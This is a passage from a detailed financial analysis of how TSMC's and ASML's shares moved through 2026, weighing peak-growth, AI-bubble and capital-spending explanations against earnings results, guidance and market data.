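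ASML's acceleration is weaker evidence of future demand than it looks. At the end of 2025 it had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, and the midpoint of its 2026 forecast required only about €28 billion of machine sales. That backlog makes the forecast believable, but it also means that the strong second half largely reflected decisions chipmakers had made in 2025 or earlier. Investors could not tell from the forecast whether new orders were peaking in April, and ASML no longer published the figure that might have shown this.

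TSMC's record also shows how easy it is to call a peak too early. Its revenue grew by 35%, 44%, 41% and 26% in the four quarters of 2025, according to Rallies' *TSMC Guides 30% 2026 Sales Growth After 26% Q4 Revenue Gain*. The 26% reported in January could have been read as the start of a decline, but the growth reported in April was 40.6%.

A slowdown could also result from limited supply. Before the results, UBS analysts wrote in a note quoted by Zerohedge that supply constraints would limit "meaningful upside" for TSMC in 2026. When factories are full, customers may wait for new factories or go to competitors, and neither would indicate weaker demand for AI chips.

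And investors already knew that TSMC expected to slow down eventually. In January TSMC forecast average growth approaching 25% a year from 2024 to 2029. Revenue grew 35.9% in 2025, so with 30% growth in 2026, the remaining three years would need to average only 20%:

(1.25⁵ / (1.359 × 1.30))^(1/3) − 1 = 20%

TSMC's ADRs rose 4.4% on the day it published that target. JPMorgan, which recommended the shares in April, also forecast slower growth in 2027 than in 2026. Peak growth could explain the April fall only if investors had started to expect a sharper slowdown than the one TSMC and its analysts had already described. The second-quarter forecast gave them no reason to, since it beat the consensus.

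TSMC's April revenue was close to plan, although TSMC (2026) reported on 8 May that it was only 17.5% higher than a year earlier. At the exchange rate TSMC had assumed, the NT$410.7 billion was about 98% of one month's share of the second-quarter forecast. The low growth rate, which seemed to support the warning-sign reading, must therefore have come mostly from a strong April in 2025 or from changes in the exchange rate.

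### An AI bubble

The bubble argument is that sales will fall, which goes further than the peak-growth argument. Cloud companies and AI developers buy chips in the hope of future income from AI. If that income disappoints, they or their investors will cut back. TSMC depends on a small number of these buyers, directly or through chip designers, so its orders would drop quickly, and ASML's would drop further. High share prices would make shareholders' losses worse. If the argument is right, customers will cancel or postpone orders, capex forecasts will drop, and there will be falls across all companies that depend on AI spending.

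None of the eight analysts on TSMC's April call asked about a bubble, although Hariharan had asked about one in January. Outside the call, the worry was usually conditional. AllMind AI's *What Happens to Taiwan Semiconductor Stock if the AI Build-Out Slows Down?*, for example, summarises an article written after the first-quarter results whose author remained positive about AI demand but thought TSMC's shares could fall if hyperscaler spending slowed.

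Valuations partly supported the argument. According to Duprey, ASML's price-earnings ratio was well above that of Applied Materials but slightly below that of Lam Research, another American toolmaker, so ASML was not alone in having a high valuation. Duprey still recommended buying ASML's shares.

TSMC's shares looked cheaper relative to forecast earnings, but that would offer investors little protection if the boom behind the forecasts ended. KGI's new price target implied earnings of NT$130 a share in 2027, and Friday's closing price was less than 16 times that. The target itself was 20 times those earnings, which KGI described as the average ratio for an upcycle, the good part of the industry's cycle. If a downturn had begun by 2027, earnings were 20% below KGI's forecast and investors would pay only 15 times earnings, the shares would be worth NT$1,560, or 23% less than on that Friday.

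TSMC's dependence on AI is harder to measure. TSMC said that AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, which is roughly $21 billion to $23 billion. High-performance computing, which includes them, reached 61% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The true AI share was probably between the two. When Charles Shi of Needham asked whether TSMC would start to count the general-purpose processors in AI data centres, Wei said that the company could not tell them apart from those in ordinary servers.

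TSMC's dependence on accelerators was likely to grow. The company expected accelerator revenue to rise each year from 2024 to 2029 by a percentage in the mid-to-high fifties, and in April Wei said the rate was heading towards the high fifties. At 57% a year, $22 billion in 2025 becomes about $134 billion in 2029. TSMC's target for total growth implies revenue of about $275 billion that year, so accelerators would bring in nearly half. The bubble argument is serious for TSMC's shareholders because the growth they were paying for came mostly from the product whose future was in dispute.

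The central question is whether AI will earn enough to pay for the data centres. Meta and Alphabet alone planned capital spending of $290 billion to $320 billion for 2026. If what they bought lasted five years on average, they would need about $61 billion of extra income a year to recover one year's spending, before paying for electricity and staff or making any profit. Each further year of spending at that rate would require a similar amount again. Some of the spending would also improve their search and advertising businesses, so not all of the income would have to come from selling AI. In April nobody could know whether the companies would earn this income, because most of it was due in later years.

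Bad news about AI income did move chip shares that month, but only after the results. On 28 April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI might miss its growth targets. The Motley Fool's *Why ASML Holdings Fell Today* (2026) reported that ASML's shares fell as much as 4.7% that day and closed down 3.3%, and described the fall as short-term profit-taking. This fall is better evidence of bubble worries than those of 15 to 17 April, because it followed bad news about an AI company's growth, and no comparable news came out on the two results days.

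Wei answered doubts about demand by saying that TSMC checked it with both its customers and their customers, mainly cloud companies. Both groups were still giving TSMC a "very strong signal and positive outlook", he told investors, according to the LSEG transcript. Asking the cloud companies directly is a sensible precaution, because in a shortage chip designers have a reason to order more than they need in the hope of getting enough. The cloud companies can tell TSMC whether they really plan to buy that many chips.

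The cloud companies' outlook is much less useful as evidence against a bubble, because if they were wrong about AI's future income, they would be just as positive until they found out. As further evidence, Wei said AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, which sharply increases the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether TSMC built token growth into its forecasts, and Wei did not say. Token counts are evidence that people use AI, but not that users pay enough to cover the cost.

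Contracts are stronger evidence than outlooks because breaking them usually costs money. In its prepared remarks, ASML (2026) said that chipmakers had long-term agreements with their own customers to back their investments, and that many memory makers had sold out for the rest of 2026 and expected shortages to continue after that. ASML did not describe the agreements' terms, so investors could not judge how well they would hold if a large buyer ran short of money.

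Some of the boldest versions of the bubble argument date from July. After TSMC's next results, The Next Web wrote that investors wanted "proof, not promises" and that an index of chip shares had fallen nearly 19% from its high. July's mood is poor evidence of how investors felt in April, when TSMC's Taipei shares closed at a record on the day of the call.

### Doubts about capital spending

People raised two objections to capital spending in April. Some doubted that it would last, while others expected it to last but disliked what it cost TSMC. Either objection would make TSMC's shares less attractive. Shares of the companies that sell it equipment and build its factories should also fall if investors expect spending to collapse, but those companies should gain if investors merely think TSMC is paying too much, because they receive the money.

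Rao doubted that demand would last, partly because of local opposition to data centres in the United States. That opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $64 billion to $162 billion between May 2024 and early 2026. Companies that cannot build data centres have nowhere to put new chips. But even the higher figure is only about half of what Meta and Alphabet together planned to spend in 2026 alone, and a company can often build a blocked project somewhere else.

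KGI named a related risk, oversupply after aggressive expansion. Wei said TSMC needs two to three years to build a factory and another one to two to bring it to full output. A factory begun in 2026 would therefore reach full output between 2029 and 2031, and the cloud companies' signals would have to remain valid until then. The risk was real, but KGI (2026) had already listed it in the same words on 9 April, a week before the results, and it recommended the shares both times.

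The first Monday after the results offered a rough test of the two objections. These are the share price moves in Taipei on 20 April, according to Focus Taiwan:

| | Business | Move |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Pays for the expansion | −0.25% |
| Marketech | Engineering services for TSMC | +10% |
| Scientech | Chip-assembly equipment | +6.32% |
| Global Unichip | TSMC subsidiary that designs custom chips | +10% |
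| Taiex | The whole market | +0.42% |

Marketech's shares rose 10%, the most the exchange allows in a day. Investors who expected TSMC to cut its spending soon are unlikely to have bid so eagerly for a company that depends on that spending. Global Unichip designs chips and has little to gain from new machines, so its rise fits confidence in demand for chips better than enthusiasm for factory building.

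The result counts against the idea that TSMC fell because investors thought the spending would not last. It is much weaker evidence that they disliked the cost. Kevin Su, the Hua Nan Securities analyst, said investors were taking profits on TSMC while its suppliers attracted buying, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody had an opinion about capex. The sample is also biased, because a daily market report names shares that moved a lot and would have left out suppliers whose shares barely changed.

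News from Iran was also moving markets. Rao noted that a ceasefire in the Strait of Hormuz lifted ADRs on Friday 17 April, after Taipei had closed, and that negotiations broke down over the weekend. These events cannot easily explain the gap between TSMC and its suppliers on Monday, since all of them traded on the same news.

ASML's New York shares fell 4.79% on the day of TSMC's results. The fall is consistent with doubts about whether spending would last, but investors may still have been reacting to ASML's own weak second-quarter forecast. TSMC can also spend more overall and still buy less from a particular supplier than that supplier had hoped, as it showed a week later when it decided to do without High-NA machines. The shares of local engineering companies are therefore a better indication of what investors thought about TSMC's total spending.

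TSMC's own figures partly support the argument about cost. On the January call, Huang said that 2-nanometre capacity cost substantially more to add than the same amount of 3-nanometre capacity, and that A14, a generation planned for 2028, would cost more still. If TSMC cannot raise its prices to match, each dollar it invests will earn less.

Huang had also assured investors in April that sales would keep growing faster than capex. In 2025, however, revenue had grown 36% and capex 37%. Capex of $56 billion in 2026 would be another 37% increase, so revenue would have to grow at least 37% to keep pace. If revenue grew 30%, capex would rise from 33% of revenue to 35%. An investor worried about the cost could fairly point out that sales could meet TSMC's April forecast and still grow more slowly than capex.

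Still, TSMC could easily afford the spending. In the first quarter its operations generated NT$699 billion in cash, and it spent about half of that, NT$351 billion, on capex. In January it expected depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on its factories and machines, to rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026. That is slower than revenue growth, so depreciation would shrink as a share of revenue that year. The 2026 spending would bring heavier charges later, and whether they hurt profits would depend on how fully TSMC used the new factories.

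The capex guidance also contained little new information. Moving towards the top of the January range added about $2 billion to the spending investors would have expected from its midpoint. Even if TSMC wasted all of that, the loss would be less than a twentieth of the $45 billion that its market value fell in Taipei. In January, TSMC's capex forecast had exceeded expectations by more, about $5 billion, and its shares rose along with equipment makers'. Even Barchart, which listed rising capex among the reasons for the April fall, called it a "calculated bet" and recommended buying the shares.

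Investors could reasonably have read the April figure as a hint of larger increases to come. Huang said capex over the next three years would be significantly higher than the $101 billion of the past three. He had said the same in January, though, and he declined to give Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley a number. In July TSMC raised its 2026 forecast to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Vested Finance's *Why did no one buy TSMC's best quarter?* reports that shares in TSMC's equipment suppliers also fell that time.

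## How the shares moved from late April to June 2026

TSMC's shares were back above their pre-results price by Monday 27 April, six trading days after they fell in Taipei. ASML's shares rose back above their own pre-results price in May, then fell below it again for two days before reaching new highs in June.

### How quickly each share recovered

TSMC closed at NT$2,085 on 16 April, just before its earnings call. Its later closing prices come from three Central News Agency reports: Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end down ahead of 40,000 points*, Chiang's *Taiwan Stock Market Closes Down 376 Points, TSMC Drops 45 NTD* (2026) and Focus Taiwan's *Led by TSMC, Taiwan shares tumble after heavy U.S. tech losses* (2026).

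| | TSMC's close | TSMC's change since 16 April | Taiex's change since 16 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | NT$2,030 | −2.6% | −0.9% |
| 20 April | NT$2,025 | −2.9% | −0.5% |
| 27 April | NT$2,265 | +8.6% | +6.7% |
| 28 April | NT$2,215 | +6.2% | +6.4% |
| 29 April | NT$2,180 | +4.6% | +5.8% |
| 30 April | NT$2,135 | +2.4% | +4.8% |
| 23 June | NT$2,490 | +19.4% | +26.8% |
| 24 June | NT$2,390 | +14.6% | +24.0% |

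The quick rebound fits the idea that short-term holders had sold to take profits. TSMC published no new financial results in those six trading days, and by 27 April its shares had risen more than the Taiex since the 16th. But US-listed chip shares were also rising. By 28 April the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks them, had climbed nearly 50% from its late-March low, according to Invezz (2026).

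TSMC then stopped leading the Taiwanese market and fell behind it. By 24 June the Taiex was up 24% and TSMC only 14.6%, which implies that the other shares in the index rose by roughly 30%. Investors were still buying chip shares. MediaTek, a Taiwanese designer of smartphone chips, gained 64% between 28 April and 24 June alone.

The Taiex gained 7,203.64 points in April, its largest monthly point gain on record. About three-quarters of that came by 16 April, before TSMC's results.

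ASML (2026) reports the average price the company paid on each day it bought back shares, which provides a consistent set of prices for ASML. These averages differ a little from closing prices because they smooth out movements within the day.

| | Average price ASML paid | Change since 14 April |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | €1,290.78 | |
| 17 April | €1,227.19 | −4.9% |
| 21 April | €1,252.94 | −2.9% |
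| 23 April | €1,223.27 | −5.2% |
| 11 May | €1,316.45 | +2.0% |
| 19 May | €1,255.36 | −2.7% |
| 20 May | €1,296.58 | +0.4% |
| 25 May | €1,427.62 | +10.6% |
| 18 June | €1,677.07 | +29.9% |
| 29 June | €1,587.15 | +23.0% |
| 30 June | €1,691.67 | +31.1% |

By 11 May ASML's shares were trading above their price on the eve of its results. They were below that price again on 18 and 19 May, but back above it from 20 May. ASML's shares recovered more slowly than TSMC's, as one would expect if investors had a more lasting reason to sell them, and ASML's weak second-quarter forecast had given investors such a reason. Two pieces of news in late April also held the shares back.

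### TSMC's decision on High-NA machines

The first came on 22 April, when TSMC presented its A13 generation of chips in California and said it would make them without High-NA machines. When a pattern is too fine for a standard EUV machine to print in one exposure, a chipmaker can split it between two or more exposures on that machine, which is called multi-patterning. TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026) describes a version that etches a single layer twice. The chipmaker can instead buy a High-NA machine, which could print the same layer in one exposure but costs about twice as much as a standard machine.

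If the two machines worked at the same speed, one High-NA exposure would have about the same machine cost as the two standard exposures it replaced. High-NA would then be cheaper overall because it saves the extra etching and mask. On any layer that a standard machine can print in one exposure, High-NA would cost twice as much for no benefit. High-NA is even harder to justify for a company that already owns many standard machines, such as TSMC, which had 56% of all EUV systems installed worldwide in 2023.

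A13 also requires little of the printing equipment. It is a slightly shrunken version of A14, the generation due a year earlier, and uses 6% less chip area, according to TSMC (2026). Customers can move their A14 designs to it with little extra work. King and Wu reported in *TSMC says ASML's latest chipmaking gear is too pricey to use* that TSMC had bought a very small number of High-NA machines for research, which Kevin Zhang, the company's deputy co-chief operating officer, called "very, very expensive". But TrendForce expects multi-patterning to become increasingly difficult as chip generations approach 1 nanometre, where chipmakers would need High-NA.

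If TSMC declined to buy High-NA machines, ASML would make up part of the lost sales by selling it more standard machines, which take twice as much time to expose a layer twice. The greater threat was to sales late in the decade. UBS had forecast that High-NA could bring in 15% to 20% of ASML's lithography machine sales by then, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC Says Prices Are Too High, ASML Shares Tumble* (2026).

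ASML's New York shares dropped from $1,470 to below $1,400 after Zhang's comments, but recovered most of the loss and closed about 1% lower. In Amsterdam they fell 3.3% the next day, according to IO+'s *Pressure on ASML share price due to postponement of TSMC order* (2026). The average price ASML paid for its own shares fell 2.2% that day, to slightly less than it had paid on 17 April, and regained about half the loss on 24 April.

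Analysts thought the news mattered little. UBS called it "a modest negative versus our base case", Benzinga reported, and Citi pointed out that TSMC had taken the same position in 2024 and 2025. Citi had not expected High-NA sales to grow much before 2028. Other ASML customers were further ahead with High-NA. Intel was using a machine to develop its 14A generation, SK Hynix had installed one in September 2025, and Samsung had received its first at the end of that year.

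Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, answered the complaint about cost at a conference in Antwerp on 19 May. He accepted that the machines were expensive but said that "over time they will lower the cost of patterning", according to Nenni's *ASML says first chips made with High-NA machines to arrive in months*. He expected customers to expose the first memory and logic products on them within a few months. DIGITIMES Asia's *ASML to deliver first High-NA chips within months despite cost concerns* (2026) reported that Intel had already run about 300,000 trial wafers through its first two machines. Trial wafers show that the machines work, but not whether High-NA is cheaper than multi-patterning in mass production.

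TSMC's later plans support the analysts who saw the decision as a delay. On 8 September ASML (2026) announced that TSMC intended to use High-NA in high-volume manufacturing from 2030, and expected the number of layers needing it to rise. The two companies also started an industry project to replace today's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones, which should make the machines more productive and so address the objection about cost. They aimed to have a complete system ready for production by 2033.

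### The OpenAI report

The second piece of news concerned demand for computing power. On Monday 27 April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after its rival Anthropic gained ground in coding and among business customers. ChatGPT had also missed a target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). ShareCompare (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told other executives she was worried about paying for future computing contracts if revenue did not grow fast enough.

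OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on computing, Roytburg wrote in *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (2026). If it could not pay, data-centre companies might cancel chip orders. OpenAI called the report that it had missed ChatGPT growth targets "prime clickbait", according to SiliconANGLE's *Chip stocks drop on report OpenAI missed ChatGPT growth targets* (2026).

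Shares in companies with close financial ties to OpenAI fell furthest on 28 April. SoftBank, OpenAI's largest investor, lost nearly 10% in Tokyo. By mid-afternoon in New York, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, was down 7%, and Oracle, which had a $300 billion data-centre partnership with OpenAI, was down about 5%. ASML and Nvidia each lost a little over 3%. The broader S&P 500 slipped only 0.49%, Invezz (2026) reported. This suggests investors worried more about OpenAI's ability to pay its bills than about AI spending as a whole. If customers were leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, much of their demand for chips would move with them.

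Gene Munster, an investor whose firm owns a stake in OpenAI, thought people were reading too much into the report. He said the computing contracts depended on how fast OpenAI grew, and that the Journal had not made clear whether the company had missed its ordinary projections or more ambitious targets. His firm's stake gives him a reason to be optimistic, but his second point is fair, because a company can miss an ambitious target and still grow quickly.

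TSMC fell 2.21% in Taipei on 28 April. Bloomberg published its summary of the report at 11:15 Taipei time, while the market was open, so the news may have contributed. Kevin Su of Hua Nan Securities instead blamed profit-taking after the Taiex passed 40,000 points, and said the drop had nothing to do with TSMC's business. MediaTek rose 7.39% that day, which makes a general fear about AI demand a less likely cause.

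### The rest of the results season

Zerohedge had suggested that the two companies' falls could signal how other chip companies' shares would react to their results. Intel was a counterexample within a week. On 23 April it forecast second-quarter revenue of $13.8 billion to $14.8 billion, above the $13 billion analysts expected, and its shares reached a record the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Intel Shares Eclipse Dot-Com Peak After Blockbuster Forecast* (2026).

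Intel is only one company, and investors had expected less of it. The midpoint of its forecast was 10% above the consensus, compared with 4% for TSMC, while ASML's midpoint was below the consensus. The three reactions are therefore consistent with investors wanting a bigger surprise after a long rally. Even so, investors would still pay more for a chip share if the news was good enough.

The wider Philadelphia index is stronger evidence. AskFuzz, a financial news aggregator, reported that it was heading for its 18th consecutive daily gain on 24 April. If the count is right, the index rose on both 15 and 16 April, so investors kept buying US-listed chip shares as a group on the days that ASML and TSMC fell in New York.

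The hyperscalers' results on 29 April were a more direct test of demand. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned capital spending of up to $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Google outpaces rivals as Big Tech's AI spending plans rise to $725bn* (2026). Three of them gave investors higher figures than before or than analysts had forecast:

| | Spending plan for 2026 | Comparison | Shares after hours |
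|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | $175–185 billion (earlier plan) | +7% |
| Microsoft | $190 billion | $152 billion (analysts' forecast) | Flat |
| Meta | $125–145 billion | $115–135 billion (earlier plan) | −6% |

Amazon's shares rose 3%. Alphabet could point to income from its spending. Its cloud revenue had grown 63% from a year earlier, to $20 billion, and it had $462 billion of cloud contracts still to fulfil. It expected to turn just over half of that into revenue over the next two years, according to Gerut's *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (2026). Meta has no comparable cloud business. When an analyst asked Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, what signs of a return he was looking for, he called it "a very technical question" and talked about building leading models and products.

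Investors were therefore distinguishing companies that could show a return on AI from those that could not yet. Meta's plan was good news for TSMC and ASML, even though Meta's shareholders disliked it.

Some of the increase paid for higher prices rather than more equipment. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to the higher cost of memory and other components. Without that, it would have planned to spend $165 billion, still well above the analysts' forecast. Much of the extra money would go to memory makers, which were among ASML's biggest customers, so ASML had more to gain from it than TSMC did.

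The spending could not keep growing at this rate for long without much higher income or more borrowing. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *AI capex is booming* reported that Barclays analysts expected the four companies and Oracle to spend nearly 90% of their operating cash flow on capex by 2027, up from 50% in 2024. But nothing in the April results suggested they were about to cut back. Alphabet expected to spend significantly more in 2027, and Microsoft expected to remain short of computing capacity at least through 2026.

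TSMC fell another 2.06% when Taipei reopened on 30 April, despite the hyperscalers' plans. The fall came after investors sold about 18 million shares in the last few minutes of trading. Bruyas reported warnings that the Taiwanese market was overheating, partly because investors had borrowed record amounts to buy shares. TSMC had lost 5.7% in three days, about twice its fall after the results, but was still above its price on 16 April.

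### The June highs and the fall of 23 June

The overheating warnings were either early or wrong. The Taiex rose another 21% between the end of April and 23 June. TSMC closed that day at NT$2,490, above the price targets that JPMorgan (NT$2,400) and KGI (NT$2,420) had set before the April results.

ASML's shares rose faster than TSMC's. ASML bought back its own shares at €1,427.62 on 25 May and at €1,677.07 on 18 June. The June price was 37% higher than the price on 17 April.

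On 23 June the Philadelphia index fell 7.87%. Micron, the American memory maker, lost about 13% the day before it was due to report, and dealers in Taipei attributed the selling to caution ahead of its results. Investors also had reason to sell after the steep gains of the previous months, and caution alone is a weak explanation for such a large fall because they had known for weeks that the results were coming. Tsai Ming-han, an analyst at Cathay Futures Consultant, said Taiwanese investors then used the American losses "as an excuse to pocket their gains".

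TSMC fell 4.02% on 24 June, to NT$2,390. Foreign institutions sold a net NT$177.42 billion of Taiwanese shares that day, the most ever in one day and more than three times what they had bought on 15 April, the day before TSMC's results. TSMC was still 18% above its close on 17 April.

By 29 June the price ASML paid for its own shares had dropped to €1,587.15, 5% below its level on 18 June. The next day, about two weeks before the second-quarter results, it rose to €1,691.67, higher than before the American sell-off.

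## Stronger results and further falls from July to December 2026

ASML's shares stayed at their end-of-June high through 1 July, when the company bought back shares at an average of €1,696.17, and then fell. On 29 July it paid €1,375.23, or 19% less. Between those dates, ASML and TSMC both reported better results than in April and raised their 2026 forecasts by much more than they had then.

### The first two weeks of July

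The selling began in New York on 1 July, the first trading day after a record quarter for chip shares. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 6.3%, according to Axios (2026). Micron and Sandisk, until then the best-performing shares in the S&P 500, each fell 10.6%, so some investors were probably taking profits on the shares that had risen most.

The prices that ASML paid in its buyback trace the rest of the fall and the recovery in August:

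| | Event | Average price ASML paid | Change since 1 July | Change since 14 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Chip shares start to fall | €1,696.17 | | +31.4% |
| 8 July | Day after Samsung's profit estimate | €1,525.93 | −10.0% | +18.2% |
| 14 July | Eve of ASML's results | €1,546.32 | −8.8% | +19.8% |
| 16 July | TSMC's results | €1,576.35 | −7.1% | +22.1% |
| 17 July | Taiex falls 6.47% | €1,527.40 | −10.0% | +18.3% |
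| 24 July | Last trading day before a report on Chinese machines | €1,571.38 | −7.4% | +21.7% |
| 29 July | Lowest price of the month | €1,375.23 | −18.9% | +6.5% |
| 14 August | Recovery | €1,596.57 | −5.9% | +23.7% |

Even on 29 July ASML was paying 6.5% more than on the eve of its April results, and 12% more than on 17 April.

Two of the early falls came on days when chip companies published good news. On one of them, 7 July, Samsung estimated that its quarterly operating profit had risen 19-fold, and its shares dropped 6.9%. *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback* (Stonor, 2026) quoted Ipek Ozkardeskaya of Swissquote, who thought expectations were starting to outrun fundamentals, as they often do late in a bull market. *AI Trade Reversal Pressures European Stocks* (Joaquim, 2026) reported that ASML closed 7.3% lower and the STOXX 600 0.5% lower. That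 gives ASML an abnormal return of −6.8%, compared with −3.8% after its results in April. ASML published no results that day, so a change of mood about AI shares was enough to cause a bigger fall than in April.

On Monday 13 July, Samsung shares fell 10%, SK Hynix shares fell 15%, their largest drop on record, and the South Korean exchange halted trading. TSMC reported a 36% rise in quarterly sales the same day, according to Semafor's *Asian chips lead global tech selloff as AI concerns grow* (2026). ASML shares fell only 1.8%, according to Trading Economics' *European Stocks Lower* (2026).

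Some of the South Korean selling had local causes. SK Hynix had listed $26.5 billion of shares in New York the previous Friday, and American institutions that bought them were reducing their holdings in Seoul. McMillan (2026), in *Taiwan Semi’s Higher Spending Is Spooking Markets. It Shouldn’t*, also pointed to new funds that aim to double the daily move of Samsung or SK Hynix. These funds accounted for up to half of daily trading in the two stocks.

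Such funds have to sell after a fall. Suppose a fund has $100 of investors' money and $200 of exposure to a share. If the share drops 10%, the fund loses $20, which leaves $80 of investors' money and $180 of exposure. To bring its exposure back to twice its investors' money, it must sell $20, whatever its managers think of the company. This forced selling probably made South Korean shares fall further than investors' changed views on chips would have done alone.

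### ASML's second quarter

ASML's second-quarter sales forecast of at most €9.0 billion, which had disappointed investors in April, turned out to be too low. On 15 July ASML (2026) reported sales of €9.33 billion. Its gross profit of €5.04 billion was 12% above the midpoint of its forecast and 5% above what analysts had expected before they saw that forecast.

Most of the surprise came from servicing and upgrades, which brought in €2.76 billion. In April ASML had told investors not to expect upgrades to be as strong again. The weak forecast was a sensible reason to sell in April, but ASML later earned the profit that the forecast had left out.

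By July analysts had lowered their second-quarter estimate from €9.1 billion to €8.80 billion, so ASML beat it by 6%. Net profit was 11% above the consensus, according to LSEG figures in Sterling and Vifflin's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (2026).

The new forecasts were a bigger surprise. ASML now expected 2026 sales of €43 billion to €45 billion, so the bottom of the range was €3 billion above the top of April's. The bank Morgan Stanley had forecast €39.4 billion, according to *ASML gains after Q2 beat, raises 2026 outlook on AI chip demand* (2026). The midpoint of ASML's third-quarter forecast was 12% above the consensus. Analysts had already expected most of April's increase in the annual forecast, but they had expected hardly any of this one.

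ASML also answered the April questions about capacity. It planned to increase output of low-NA EUV machines by 30% in 2027, from about 65 to about 85, and was "investigating" another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. Sterling and Vifflin reported a 30% increase in each year, but ASML had committed only to the first. It had already promised at least 80 machines for 2027, so the new commitment added about five, worth roughly €1.1 billion at the price SK Hynix appears to be paying.

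Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said customers had booked nearly all the EUV capacity through 2027. In April, Roger Dassen, the finance chief, had said the figure of 80 depended on demand, and the bookings removed that condition. Dassen now said the plan allowed for orders from Terafab, Elon Musk's chip project. Analysts had asked about Terafab in April as a threat to TSMC, but ASML can sell machines to both.

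JPMorgan's analysts said pessimists had described ASML as short of capacity or unable to grow, but the company was now "virtually guiding 30% growth in the next two years". ASML's shares rose 7% in the morning, then lost the whole gain as chip shares fell again, according to Joaquim's *European Stocks Close Mixed* (2026). Newsquawk's *European Market Wrap* (2026) reported them up 0.5% near the close. ASML's New York shares fell, according to Vested Finance.

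In April, ASML fell while other European technology shares rose, which suggests that investors disliked something about ASML. In July, by contrast, its shares initially rose on its results, then lost the gain during a sell-off across the industry.

### TSMC's second quarter and the Arizona expansion

TSMC reported second-quarter revenue of $40.2 billion on 16 July, slightly more than the $39.9 billion analysts expected. McMillan reported earnings of $4.31 per ADR against a forecast of $3.80, but a one-off gain inflated them. TSMC earned NT$27.25 per Taipei share, of which NT$2.24 came from its stake in Vanguard, a smaller Taiwanese foundry. Without that gain, earnings would have been about $3.96 per ADR, 4% above the forecast instead of 13%.

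TSMC now expected revenue to grow slightly more than 40% in 2026. It raised its capex forecast from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. Wei, the chief executive, said the money would pay for at least four more factories, according to the LSEG transcript. He gave no timetable and said the schedule would depend on the market.

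TSMC closed up 1.2% in Taipei before the call began. In New York, its ADRs fell 3.5% during the session and closed down more than 2%, while the Philadelphia index lost 4.2%. The Daily Upside's *Wall Street Balks at TSMC’s $100 Billion Bet on Growing AI Demand* attributed the fall to fears, revived by the Arizona plan, that companies were spending too much on AI. TNW's *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue. Its stock fell 4%* (2026) attributed it to the higher capex forecast.

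On Friday TSMC's Taipei shares fell about 7%, according to Vested Finance. The Taiex fell 6.47%. If TSMC still made up about 44% of the index, the other shares fell about 6% on average, so TSMC did only about one percentage point worse than they did. In April the gap had been about three points, although TSMC's fall was much smaller. The July news may have pulled other shares down too, but investors were not singling out TSMC.

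The Chinese company Moonshot also unsettled investors on Friday by releasing Kimi K3, an AI model that it said rivalled the best American systems at a fraction of the price. Investors may have concluded that AI developers would need fewer chips. Goldman Sachs had reported that week that hedge funds' net holdings of AI and chip shares were at their lowest of the year.

The complaint about cost had a stronger basis than in April, when Wendell Huang, the finance chief, said that sales would keep growing faster than capex if TSMC did its job right. At the midpoint of the new forecast, capex would rise 52% in 2026, compared with revenue growth of just over 40%. Capex would equal about 36% of revenue, up from 33% in 2025.

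Some of the extra money would go toward higher equipment prices instead of more machines. According to Vested Finance, Huang said equipment had become more expensive, and Morgan Stanley considered that bad for margins. TSMC's free cash flow fell 17.5% from the first quarter, to $9.09 billion, even though its operations generated more cash. Huang also told CNBC that a factory in the United States cost four to five times as much to build as one in Taiwan.

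TSMC's forecast of a lower operating margin gave investors another reason for caution. TSMC (2026) reported a margin of 60.3% for the second quarter but forecast 56% to 58% for the third as production of 2-nanometre chips expanded. At the midpoints of its forecasts, revenue would rise 12% from the second quarter but operating profit only about 6%.

McMillan, who owned TSMC shares and bought more that day, argued that the spending should reassure investors because chips were so scarce that TSMC would still find buyers if AI companies had ordered too many. This is plausible if orders fell modestly but much less convincing if they fell sharply, because high-performance computing by then brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue and Wei described demand for consumer products as under pressure.

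Wei addressed part of the worry about overspending by telling analysts that TSMC inspected its customers' data-centre buildings and racks to make sure its chips were not piling up unused. Inspections are more reliable than asking customers about demand, which he had described doing in April. They can show whether customers are hoarding chips, but not whether the chips will earn enough to cover their cost.

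Others thought the shares were too expensive. Semafor's *Markets sink on global selloff in chip stocks* (2026) quoted an investment executive who said AI shares were "being priced on perfection". TSMC's valuation gives this view only limited support. Before the results, Vested Finance put the company's shares at about 20 times expected earnings, above their five-year average of 18 but below the ratio of about 26 that Barchart had given in April. The Vested Finance and Barchart figures may cover different years' earnings, but they suggest that profit forecasts had risen faster than the share price.

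TSMC's ADRs ended the week near $398, their lowest close in two months but still 9% above their close on 16 April. After the results, three brokers set price targets ranging from $440 at TD Cowen to $650 at Barclays.

### What happened to equipment suppliers

Vested Finance reported that shares in TSMC's equipment suppliers fell, and took this as support for the worry about spending. If investors had disliked only the cost to TSMC, those shares should have risen.

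But TSMC's news cannot fully explain the losses at American suppliers, whose shares had been falling for two weeks before TSMC announced anything. On 1 July, KLA lost 12%, Applied Materials 10% and Lam Research 9.7%. At one point KLA was down 29.5% for the month, Lam 27.7% and Applied Materials 26.7%, according to Morningstar's *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*.

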